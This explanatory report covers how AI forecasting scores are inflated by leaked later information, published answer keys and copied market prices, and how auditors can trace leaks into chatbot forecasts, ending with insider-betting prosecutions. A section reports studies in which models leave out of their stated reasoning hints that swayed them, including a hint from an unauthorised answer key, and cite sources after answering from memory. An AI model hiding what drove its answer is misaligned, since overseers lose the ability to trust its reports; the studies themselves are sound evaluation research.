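Grok also made errors about the war while people were praising its forecast. A strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February. When users asked Grok about videos of the attack, it identified them as footage of a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, according to ASL19. The fact-checking site BOOM found that Grok gave three conflicting accounts of one video of an attack on an Iranian school.

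## How leaked answers inflate forecasting tests

Researchers test forecasting models on hundreds of questions at a time, so one lucky date hardly affects the score. But search can still contaminate a test in three ways:

- In a backtest, which uses events that have already happened, a search can return news from after the date of the supposed forecast.
- A search can find a published answer key, which contains the test's own questions and answers.
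- A search can find a forecast made by people, such as a market price, and the model can copy it.

Researchers call all the later news in a backtest "leakage", although its publishers usually didn't break any promise. Such news distorts a score in the same way as a leaked secret.

### Later information in backtests

Researchers like backtests because they get results the same day instead of waiting months for events to happen. They usually keep later news out with a search engine's date filter, which should return only pages from before a chosen cutoff.

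*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, with each cutoff set to the day the question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches per question, and the researchers used Google's filter to collect about 100 pages for each question. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the answer outright), with 3 meaning a major hint.

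| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

Two people rated 134 of the pages and agreed with the model on 76% of them. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

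El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, whose answers it could not have learned in training. Without any pages, its Brier score was 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. It scored 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only the pages rated 3 or 4. Search therefore improved the forecasts on these questions almost entirely by supplying later information.

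The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 overstates the inflation in a typical backtest, because the researchers picked questions for which Google had found the answer and gave the model the leaking pages without the 70 or so clean pages that would normally surround them. If the score improved by that much on 41% of questions and stayed the same on the rest, the average would be 0.187, an improvement of 0.055. That is still twice the gap between the best and worst of the four models that Tao and colleagues ranked in ForecastGym.

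Later information got past the filters in four ways:

- People update old pages. One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, to which its owners had added launches up to 2023.
- New material appears beside old articles. For the same question, Google found an article from 2016 with a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.
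- Pages show the wrong date. One gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question about whether NATO would gain a member before 2024.
- Silence can give the answer away. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war.

More recent cutoffs reduced leaks but did not eliminate them. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

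Search services built for AI have the same weakness. Tao and colleagues took 60 questions from September 2026 and repeated their searches after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters on, the results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Exa was the worst. Its filter removed every result dated too late but let through the 61% that had no date. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with results the researchers had recorded while the questions were open.

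Even with a perfect date filter, search results can hint at later events, because today's search engine decides which of the old pages come first. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. They can't prove that a search in 2018 would have looked different, but it probably would have. In a backtest of the Alderby merger, a search for Alderby might likewise rank an old article about Corvane first, because so many people later read about the two companies together.

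The choice of questions can also reveal answers, even to a model without search. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. To grade a model's forecast on this question in 2025, a researcher must already know the answer. Because the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, that answer can only be "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

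Questions that researchers write from old news reports have a similar flaw. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. The researchers estimated, subjectively by their own admission, that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way. Even simple classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

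### Published answer keys

Test makers often post their questions and answers online for others to use, and a model with search may find them there. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in three search agents from Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, each agent retrieved a copy of the test from the dataset site Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the copy, and gave that instead.

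When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole test is only about half a point. That matters mainly when two leading models have very close scores. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

Answers can turn up in many other places. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) studied six medical tests, whose questions often appear on exam-preparation sites and forums. It distinguished three levels of contamination: a search result that points to the test, a page that contains the question, and a page that contains both the question and its answer. Only the last reliably helped the agents. Alibaba's agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, found the answer online nearly a quarter of the time on questions from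 Indian medical entrance exams, but only about 3% of the time on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. That figure seems to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions with no sign of contamination. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could raise its overall score by at most two points. Some of the difference probably arose because the uncontaminated questions were harder.

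A high contamination rate doesn't necessarily inflate scores, either. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. It got 99% right with search and 97% without, so those pages added little to its score.

Like these tests of knowledge, backtests of forecasting have answer keys. Metaculus shows the outcome on each settled question's page, so an agent that searches for a question's wording may find the result directly below it.

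### Searching or remembering

A model may also do well on a search test because it learned the answers in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) separates searching from recall. The researchers first ran models without search on BrowseComp, a popular test of difficult web searches. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, still answered 44.5% of the questions within four attempts.

Next they let the models search a collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answers. MiniMax M2.5 dropped to 8%, and all six models did worse than they had without search. The models had often guessed an answer from memory and searched for confirmation, and when they found none, they abandoned correct guesses.

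The researchers then had people write 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, ten of the eleven models scored between 23 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people found the two tests about equally hard. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 43.2%.

A model's score on fresh questions better predicts whether it would find a new leak such as the banker's post. But the questions don't stay fresh for long, because newer models will learn the facts in training and the paper prints the answers to two of its questions. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses AI agents to write replacements as old questions become too well known.

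### Copied human forecasts

Suppose the Corvane contract trades at 45 cents. A model that finds this price and answers "45%" will score as well as the market without judging the merger at all. If it does this on every question, its developer can truthfully say that it matches the market, but the score is evidence only that the model can look up prices.

This matters for ForecastBench, the best-known comparison between AI systems and people. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the organisers supply a recent price for each of these. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so competes with these systems, but the figure comes from ForecastBench's organisers.

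*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, analyses 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench, whose organisers run some standard models twice, once with the market price and once without it. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' own judgement made the forecasts slightly worse.

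A model that has read the same news as the traders may reach the same conclusion, so a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying. The human forecasters on ForecastBench saw prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd. With Brier scores, this is

Edge = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

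where p is the model's forecast, m is the market price, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A copier's edge is zero, and a negative edge means a better forecast than the market's. ForecastBench scores its market questions in this way, using the price on the day forecasts are due. By Dominus's figures, the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, have an average edge of −0.0173. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, has −0.0220. Of the 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was reliably better once Dominus had allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

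This measure gives a model no credit for repeating a price, even one that an insider has moved, but it still rewards a model for finding a leak that traders have missed. If the market is at 20% and a model forecasts 95% because it has found the banker's post, the model's edge after Alderby's announcement is 0.0025 − 0.64, or about −0.64, which would look like extraordinary skill.

### Live tests in late 2026

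A live test asks about events that have not happened yet, so a search can't find the outcome. The main live tests give models different information:

| Test | What models can use |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Any tools or sources, plus the supplied market prices |
| FutureEval, run by Metaculus | Whatever the makers of each bot choose; in spring 2026, each question was open for 90 minutes |
| Prophet Arena | A shared set of sources, which makes models easier to compare |
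| ForecastGym | Search results recorded while the questions were open, with the questions' own market prices hidden |

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that people were still ahead on ForecastBench in October 2025. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in the questions. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

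FutureEval compares bots and professional forecasters more directly, because both answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This gap is far too small to be statistically significant, and it is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But four of the professionals individually finished ahead of every bot.

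Bots also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, while the contest was still under way (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

ForecastGym compares models with the market instead of with individual people. With market prices hidden, the four ranked models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244 on their final forecasts, while the market scored 0.176 (lower is better). When the researchers let Gemini 3.8 Flash see market quotes and trade, its score improved by 0.018 but was still worse than the market's. The best systems elsewhere may forecast better, but some of their accuracy may also come from market prices.

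### Leaks in live tests

Live tests keep out later information, but not copied odds or insider leaks such as the banker's post. FutureEval's short window makes it harder to copy other forecasters' answers to the same question, but it doesn't protect against a leak that came out before the question opened.

Such leaks probably affect few questions. Half of ForecastBench's questions concern data such as share prices and economic statistics. About half of its prediction-market questions already have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. In ForecastGym, more than half of the recorded forecasting points concern ordinary sports bets.

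A few leaks could still change a ranking. The edges of Cassi's system and the superforecasters differ by 0.0047. If a forecaster who would otherwise say 50% finds a true leak and assigns 95% to the correct outcome, the Brier score on that question improves by 0.2475. One such leak in about every 53 questions would account for the whole difference. There is no sign that Cassi's system benefited from leaks, and people can find leaks too, but nobody seems to have checked the leading entries for them.

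One leak can also improve many answers. Paleka and colleagues note that a single event, such as an election, can determine the answers to a large share of a test's questions. Someone who had learned the date of the strike on Iran could also have done better on questions about oil prices, airline routes and the Geneva talks.

### Remedies and their costs

The best protection against later information in a backtest is a frozen snapshot, a stored copy of what a search returned at the time. Tao and colleagues searched every two days while their questions were open and kept 131,000 results for 150 questions. They stored the results in the order the search services returned them, so later knowledge didn't affect the ranking either. Bench to the Future, an earlier test, stores old pages but uses today's Google to rank them.

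Snapshots have several drawbacks. Researchers have to start collecting before anyone knows the outcomes, and a model can't run a search that nobody recorded. When models in ForecastGym did much worse than the market, the most common cause was that the stored results lacked some public fact. Snapshots also go out of date, since a model trained later may remember the outcomes. Tao and colleagues therefore excluded GPT-6.1 Sol from their ranking, because it came out after their questions had settled. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that researchers still need to check whether results from such replays agree with those from live tests.

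Filtering today's web takes fewer resources. The system in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to block pages containing information from after the forecast date before the forecasting model sees them. The forecasting model can search for anything, but the filter will miss some pages. Paleka and colleagues also warn that filtering can make a backtest too easy. If a news site published a misleading report and later corrected it, the filter blocks the corrected page, so the model never sees the error that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

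Blocking whole sites is simpler still, but when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, overall scores fell only modestly. They suspected that other sites also held copies of the answers. Allowing only trusted sites works better if the questions didn't come from those sites. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no answers to the 100 medical exam questions, but it found answers to 78% of the questions on a test built from PubMed articles.

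An evaluator can also block prediction markets, though news articles sometimes repeat their odds. Blocking the markets makes the test a better measure of judgement but a worse guide to how well the product works for users, who can normally benefit from the odds.

Published logs let other people check where an answer came from, though they do not keep anything out of a test. Wang and colleagues want developers to release the search terms, the pages visited and the evidence taken from them. The commercial research agents they tested provided only a summary and a list of addresses. Full logs take a lot of work to read, and El Lahib and colleagues needed a model to check more than 73,000 pages. Logs can also spread answer keys, so Han and colleagues blacked out the answer in one of their published examples.

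For insider leaks, logs and snapshots are the most useful of these remedies, as long as they keep the text of each page and not just its address. An investigator with only the address of the banker's deleted post would find nothing there.

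## Telling inference from leaked information

Suppose a chatbot puts the chance that an invented country will attack its neighbour by Sunday at 55%. It gives two reasons: news photographs show tanks gathering at the border, and an anonymous post on X gives Saturday as the date of the attack. The tanks are an indicator that anyone may use, but the post may be a leak. To find out how much of the 55% depends on the post, an auditor can take five steps:

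1. Save the search log.
2. Split the model's reasons into separate claims.
3. Trace each claim to its earliest public source.
4. Remove the suspect sources and any market odds, and run the model again.
5. Compare the probabilities.

### Saving the log

The auditor needs the model's search terms and the full text of everything the searches returned, as with Grok's date for the strike on Iran. That includes results the model never opened, because it may have relied on their snippets. The auditor also needs the exact question, the model's version and settings, and any reasoning it wrote before answering.

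Checking today's web instead is unreliable because people delete posts and chatbots can keep repeating material from pages that are no longer online. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) took ten of their own test websites offline and told automated visitors to stay away from ten others. Of the 18 chatbots that had repeated material from the sites, 12 kept repeating it in both cases. An auditor who finds a page gone therefore can't assume the model couldn't read it.

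### Splitting and tracing the claims

A sentence like "tanks have reached the border and the attack is set for Saturday" combines two claims with different origins. The auditor has to split it into single statements that someone could check separately.

Tracing a claim means finding out when it first became public, and the model's own dates are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, had to forecast as of 1 September 2018 whether Elon Musk would face sanctions over a tweet about buying out Tesla. Three of its seven claims concerned a settlement with the US financial regulator, and the model dated all three to late August. The settlement was from 29 September, so the model was using news from after the forecast date and giving it false dates.

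For a suspected leak, the auditor also needs to know who published the claim first and how that person could have known it. Links, quotations and shared spelling mistakes show who copied whom. The auditor can then mark each claim as properly public, leaked or of unknown origin. Most anonymous posts will stay in the "unknown" group, and moving them to another group without evidence would prejudge the result.

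### Running the model again

Running a system again with one input removed is called *ablation*. The auditor gives the model the same question and the stored pages, leaving out the tanks, the post or both. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor might run each version 20 times and take the average:

| What the model can read | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither the tanks nor the post | 5% |
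| The tanks only | 15% |
| The post only | 35% |
| Both | 55% |

The post adds 30 percentage points on its own and 40 when the model also has information about the tanks, which makes sense because a date for an attack is easier to believe when an army is in position.

These comparisons need a control, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They altered passages that a model had read and counted how often it then cited them. In one version of the test, they picked passages that the model was already citing, so the rate without the alteration was 100%. The model cited the altered passages 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like a strong effect without that baseline. For the forecast, a suitable control is to remove a harmless page of about the same length. If that also lowers the forecast by 10 points, the auditor should give less weight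 to the 40-point drop.

Market odds complicate the test. Suppose the stored pages also include a prediction-market contract on the attack, and some of its traders had read the post. The forecast might stay near 50% if the auditor removes only the post or only the odds, but drop to 15% if both are removed. An auditor who removed one source at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The odds also reflect honest traders' judgments about the tanks, so removing them discards some legitimate information.

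### Dividing the forecast between the claims

Is the post worth 30 points or 40? Zhang and colleagues settle such questions with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of teamwork fairly. A claim's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the forecast over every order in which the model could learn the claims. Two claims have only two orders:

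Tanks first: the tanks add 0.10, then the post adds 0.40  
Post first: the post adds 0.30, then the tanks add 0.20

The tanks' average contribution is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15, and the post's is (0.40 + 0.30)/2 = 0.35. These add up to 0.50, the full rise from 5% to 55%.

Zhang and colleagues then calculate what they call the Shapley-weighted Decision-Critical Leakage Rate:

Leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

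Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim *i*, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim became public after the date of the supposed forecast and 0 otherwise. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a claim that lowers the forecast counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

Like the banker's post about the merger, the anonymous post passes this test. To look for leaked secrets, the auditor can change the meaning of ℓᵢ, so that it is 1 if the claim originated in a leak. Zhang and colleagues do not propose this, but the arithmetic still works:

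(0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 0) / 0.50 = 70%

If the post was a leak, 70% of the rise in the forecast rests on leaked information. If it was a lucky guess or a hoax, none of it does. An auditor who can't determine which should report a range of 0% to 70%.

### The method in practice

Zhang and colleagues automated their test in four phases.

1. A language model splits the written reasons into claims and sorts them into nine categories, such as definitions, events and measurements.
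2. The forecasting model answers again with different subsets of the claims, which gives their Shapley values.
3. Meanwhile, the system works out which claims came too late. The category alone settles 30% to 50% of them, since a definition is never too late and the outcome always is. For the others a model checks the date, and searches for the earliest source if the date is missing or implausible.
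4. The system combines the values and the dates into the leakage rate.

Twenty claims have more than a million subsets, so the second phase tests a sample of at most 1,200. For the forecast about Musk, the rate was 46%. The claim with the most weight, that the settlement included a $20 million fine, revealed the answer.

The researchers also built TimeSPEC, a forecasting system that checks claims before it answers. One model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast, then a supervising model looks for claims with information from after the cutoff date. If it finds any, the first model searches again. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

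They compared four methods on 2,769 yes-or-no questions, using Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the lowest and highest leakage rates among the three models.

| Method | Questions settled before training ended | Questions settled after training ended |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 1.0% to 5.2% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| The same, with claims checked from memory | 0.8% to 1.7% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
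| Date-filtered search | 4.7% to 13.1% | 16.7% to 18.5% |
| TimeSPEC | 0.8% to 1.8% | 2.7% to 4.2% |

The right-hand column shows the control group described earlier, in which search was the only source of later news. TimeSPEC removed most of that news. On the older questions, TimeSPEC's Brier scores were only 0.003 to 0.015 worse than those of search without checking.

These results may overstate TimeSPEC's performance, because its supervisor uses the same nine categories and the same search service as the test used to evaluate it. If both miss a late claim, the measured leakage rate will be too low.

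The checking lowers accuracy more on some subjects than on others. When Qwen3.5-35B estimated the salaries in basketball players' new contracts, it was off by an average of 11% with date-filtered search and 31% with TimeSPEC. Most of its apparent skill with salaries came from access to later news. On US Supreme Court cases, its Brier score (lower is better) rose only from 0.165 to 0.182. Lawyers argue those cases in public, whereas few people know about a player's salary or a merger before it is announced.

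In the salary test with search, the most influential claim was too late in 75% of cases, so an auditor with little time should check that claim first.

### Testing a whole record

An evaluator with hundreds of a model's forecasts can use three comparisons to look for patterns that leaks would leave, even without knowing where any single answer came from.

One comparison is between questions that have insiders, such as whether a merger will be announced next week, and questions that have none, such as how much rain will fall. Search helps with both, since it can find weather forecasts, so the evaluator should measure how much more it helps with mergers. Suppose search improves a model's Brier score by 0.03 on weather and by 0.10 on mergers. Leaks could explain the extra 0.07, but so could ordinary business news. Adding questions about elections would help separate these explanations, because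 elections get plenty of news coverage and have few insiders. If search improves election forecasts by only 0.03 too, leaks become a more likely explanation.

If the benefit of search varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the evaluator needs about 130 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 in average benefit.

Investigators can also compare a model's accuracy about *when* something happens with its accuracy about *whether* it happens. Public evidence is usually a better guide to whether than to when, as Fan and colleagues found with Polymarket prices, while a leak often includes a date. A model that is ordinary at predicting whether governments will act but very good at naming the day deserves a closer look. If a good forecaster without leaks has a 5% chance of naming the right day for each of 40 surprise events, it would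 be right about twice. The chance of it being right eight times or more is less than one in a thousand, if the events are unrelated.

The evaluator has to leave out events whose dates are announced in advance, such as central-bank decisions. Deadlines and scheduled talks can also narrow down the dates of other events, as they did before the strike on Iran. Comparing the model with human forecasters on the same events partly controls for these clues.

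The remaining comparison is between forecasts made before and after a suspect post. For example, an evaluator could ask two copies of the same model about the Alderby merger every ten minutes, with only one copy able to search X.

| Time on 12 March | With X | Without X |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | 35% | 35% |
| 9.20 | 90% | 35% |
| 13.10 | 92% | 50% |

The banker posted at 9.10, and only the copy with access to X reacted. The other copy moved at one o'clock, when the newsletter reported the rise in Corvane's share price. If both copies had jumped at 9.20, the evaluator would have looked for a news story instead. A jump at nine o'clock, before the post, would have ruled out the post as the cause.

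The forecasts have to be frequent enough to show a jump right after a post. ForecastGym's stored searches are two days apart, which is fine for most news but not frequent enough for a post that was online for half an hour. Even a sharp jump shows only that the post affected the forecast, not that the leak was real, since a convincing hoax would have the same effect.

None of these patterns proves that a model used leaked information, because it could just be good at questions about mergers or dates. But an evaluator can use them to choose which answers to audit individually. If the model's advantage on mergers disappears when the evaluator leaves out deals known to have leaked, the advantage probably didn't come from general skill.

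### Planted markers

The owner of a secret can sometimes prepare for a leak by planting a made-up detail that exists in only one place. Anyone who repeats that detail must have got it from there, directly or through others. Security researchers call such details canary tokens.

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos planted bait in about two million prompts. The bait consisted of unique web links and working passwords, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). It existed nowhere else, so when somebody used a key, Dragos knew that somebody had read the prompt (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). According to Dragos's own report, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the bait exposed three breaches at AI providers. In the largest breach, the attackers tried some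 of the keys within hours. None of the three providers had noticed the intruders until Dragos told them.

Dragos looked for secrets that escape from AI services, while Seiden and colleagues used markers to follow information from the web into chatbots' answers. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten details, such as a home town, that changed with the visitor. If a site gave "New York" to Google's web crawler and "Los Angeles" to another visitor, a chatbot that answered "New York" must have got the page through Google.

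The researchers waited two months, then questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 repeated markers. Grok gave some details that the sites had shown only to Google's crawler and others that they had shown only to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary web browsers. xAI had not publicly documented either route. Markers can therefore show how a chatbot gets its information even when its provider has not disclosed this.

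A chatbot could also produce a marker by chance. Seiden and colleagues drew each detail from at least 1,000 possibilities and ignored any visitor linked to an answer by only one match, so the chance of two accidental matches was about one in a million. They also discarded matches on numbers, because chatbots round them or mention years for unrelated reasons.

Alderby could use the same technique by giving each of the sixty people who know about the merger a document with a different code name for the deal. If a chatbot then calls the deal "Project Heron", it can't have inferred the name from flight records, and Alderby knows whose copy got out. This would work well for a document that someone exposes by mistake, but it would not have caught the banker, who posted the date without a code name.

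The absence of a marker in an answer is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the model may have read the marked page and left the detail out. If a marker does appear, it shows only that the leaked text reached the answer. The auditor still has to remove the leaked text and run the model again to see whether that text changed the forecast.

Outside evaluators can plant markers too. They could post a rumour about an invented company, so that nobody loses money trading on it, and time how long each chatbot takes to repeat it. They could then delete the post and see how long the chatbots keep repeating the rumour.

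### Reasons that the model leaves out

If the chatbot had read the anonymous post but mentioned only the tanks, a method that starts from its written reasons, such as Zhang and colleagues' leakage rate, would give the post no weight.

Models sometimes leave out things that influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, and then with hints pointing to a particular wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 70% of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

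One of the hints resembled a leak because it gave an answer purportedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. When this hint changed a model's choice, the model acknowledged it in its reasoning 79% of the time, more often than for any other hint. The reasoning omitted that acknowledgement in the remaining cases, about one in five.

Young cites worse earlier results from a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75% in Young's own test. But Young used more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledgement, so models may not have become much more likely to acknowledge hints.

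Users see less than an auditor who can read the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning traces and never in an answer. Part of the gap may be harmless, because multiple-choice answers can be very short. But a forecast that gives a few reasons can be just as selective about what it mentions.

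Another experiment that Young cites, by Cornish and Rogers, is more worrying for audits of leaks. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An accurate leak is a helpful hint, so if forecasting models behave the same way, they will be least likely to mention the leaks that make their forecasts look good. However, logic puzzles differ greatly from merger forecasts, and the experiment tested a single model from early 2025.

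Citations have a similar weakness. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model can answer from memory and then add a source that matches the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested for this by copying a model's own statement into other documents and asking the question again. The model sometimes cited the altered documents, and the paper suggests that this behaviour is probably common.

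Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. In one case it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there. Citations moved this way in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model did no better overall. Larger models may be more reliable, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the answer came from the cited page.

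Removing sources avoids much of this problem. If the forecast falls from 55% to 15% when the auditor removes the post from the stored pages, the post influenced the forecast, whether or not the model mentioned it. The auditor should therefore remove every suspect page the search returned, including those the answer doesn't cite.

### Copies and unknown origins

If the auditor removes only the original anonymous post, the model can still read any copies, and the post will seem unimportant. The auditor can instead remove every page that gives Saturday as the date, but this may remove too much, because a journalist could have learned the date independently or an analyst could have guessed it.

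Running both tests gives a range for the post's effect. If the forecast falls to 48% without the original post and to 15% without any mention of Saturday, the post and its copies account for between 7 and 40 percentage points. The auditor can narrow this range by removing only pages that clearly copied the post. The wider test should also remove any market price that the post has moved, even if the price page doesn't mention Saturday.

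It may be impossible to establish that the post was a leak. The Cabinet Office could question officials and still failed to find the source of the Budget leak. An auditor usually can't question anyone, and an anonymous poster may have been guessing. If the attack comes on Saturday, that is only weak evidence of a leak, as it was with Grok's date for Iran.

### What a provider can establish, and what an outsider can

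The company that runs the chatbot can do most of the audit on its own. An outside evaluator can do some of it, with less certainty.

| Question | Provider | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model retrieve the post? | Yes, from the search log | Only if the answer cites it, quotes it or repeats a marker |
| Did the post change the forecast? | Yes, by running the model again with the stored pages | Roughly, by blocking the source in new searches |
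| Does the model's record show signs of leaks? | Yes | Yes, with enough dated forecasts |
| Was the post a leak? | Not without outside help | Not without outside help |

The provider has this advantage only if it keeps the log, the text of the pages and a working copy of the model that gave the answer. Some business customers ask providers not to keep their requests, which protects the customers' secrets but may leave nothing to audit.

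Outsiders can do more with developer tools than with the ordinary chatbot. xAI's tool, for example, lets them exclude the account that published the post and ask the question again. The filter is incomplete, though, and each new search may return different pages for unrelated reasons. Running the question many times with and without the exclusion would average out some of that variation, but it would only show how the model behaves now that the post has spread, not how it behaved when it gave the 55%.

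To keep search results from changing between tests, an evaluator can run the searches independently, store the pages and give them to the model directly. The evaluator can then repeat the test with the same pages or with any page removed. But this test leaves out the provider's own search, which may be what found the leak.

The government that was planning the attack is in the best position to judge whether the post broke a duty of confidence, because it knows who knew the date and could compare those names with whatever information X has about the account. But it has a good reason not to tell an auditor, since confirming that the post was a leak would confirm the date.

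## What the law says about passing on leaked information

In the merger example, the banker leaked a secret, the newsletter repeated a trace of it, and a trader bought shares because of it. The law treats leaking, republishing and trading as separate acts, so the banker and the trader may have committed offences even if the newsletter did nothing wrong.

A chatbot that repeats the banker's post is most like the newsletter. No court in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Israel seems to have decided whether an AI provider is liable for repeating a leak that was already public, so for now lawyers must apply rules written for people and newspapers.

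### Two prosecutions over bets on military operations

In February 2026 Israeli authorities announced that they had indicted a military reservist and a civilian for allegedly betting on Polymarket using classified information, which the reservist had access to through military service. The charges included security offences and bribery, so the case is more about the misuse of a military secret than about whether the bet itself was legal.

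Other Israeli cases followed. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* cites an air force officer's claim in May that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling". In August, prosecutors were expected to charge an air force major with breach of trust, pending a hearing, according to The Yeshiva World's *BETTING SCANDAL*.

The American case concerns Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces master sergeant who helped plan and carry out the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The indictment alleges that Van Dyke spent $33,934 on 13 Polymarket trades between 27 December and 2 January and made $409,881 in profit. Prosecutors charged him in April, and he has pleaded not guilty. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) calls his the first insider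 trading trial involving a prediction market. Opening statements were due on 8 December.

Sidley's *White Collar Defense and Investigations Update* (2026) explains that three of the five charges, and all of a parallel civil case, depend on whether the contracts were "swaps" under the Commodity Exchange Act. A contract that pays out when an event occurs can be a swap if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The defence argues that the contracts were simply bets. The judge, Margaret Garnett, refused to dismiss the case and left the question for trial.

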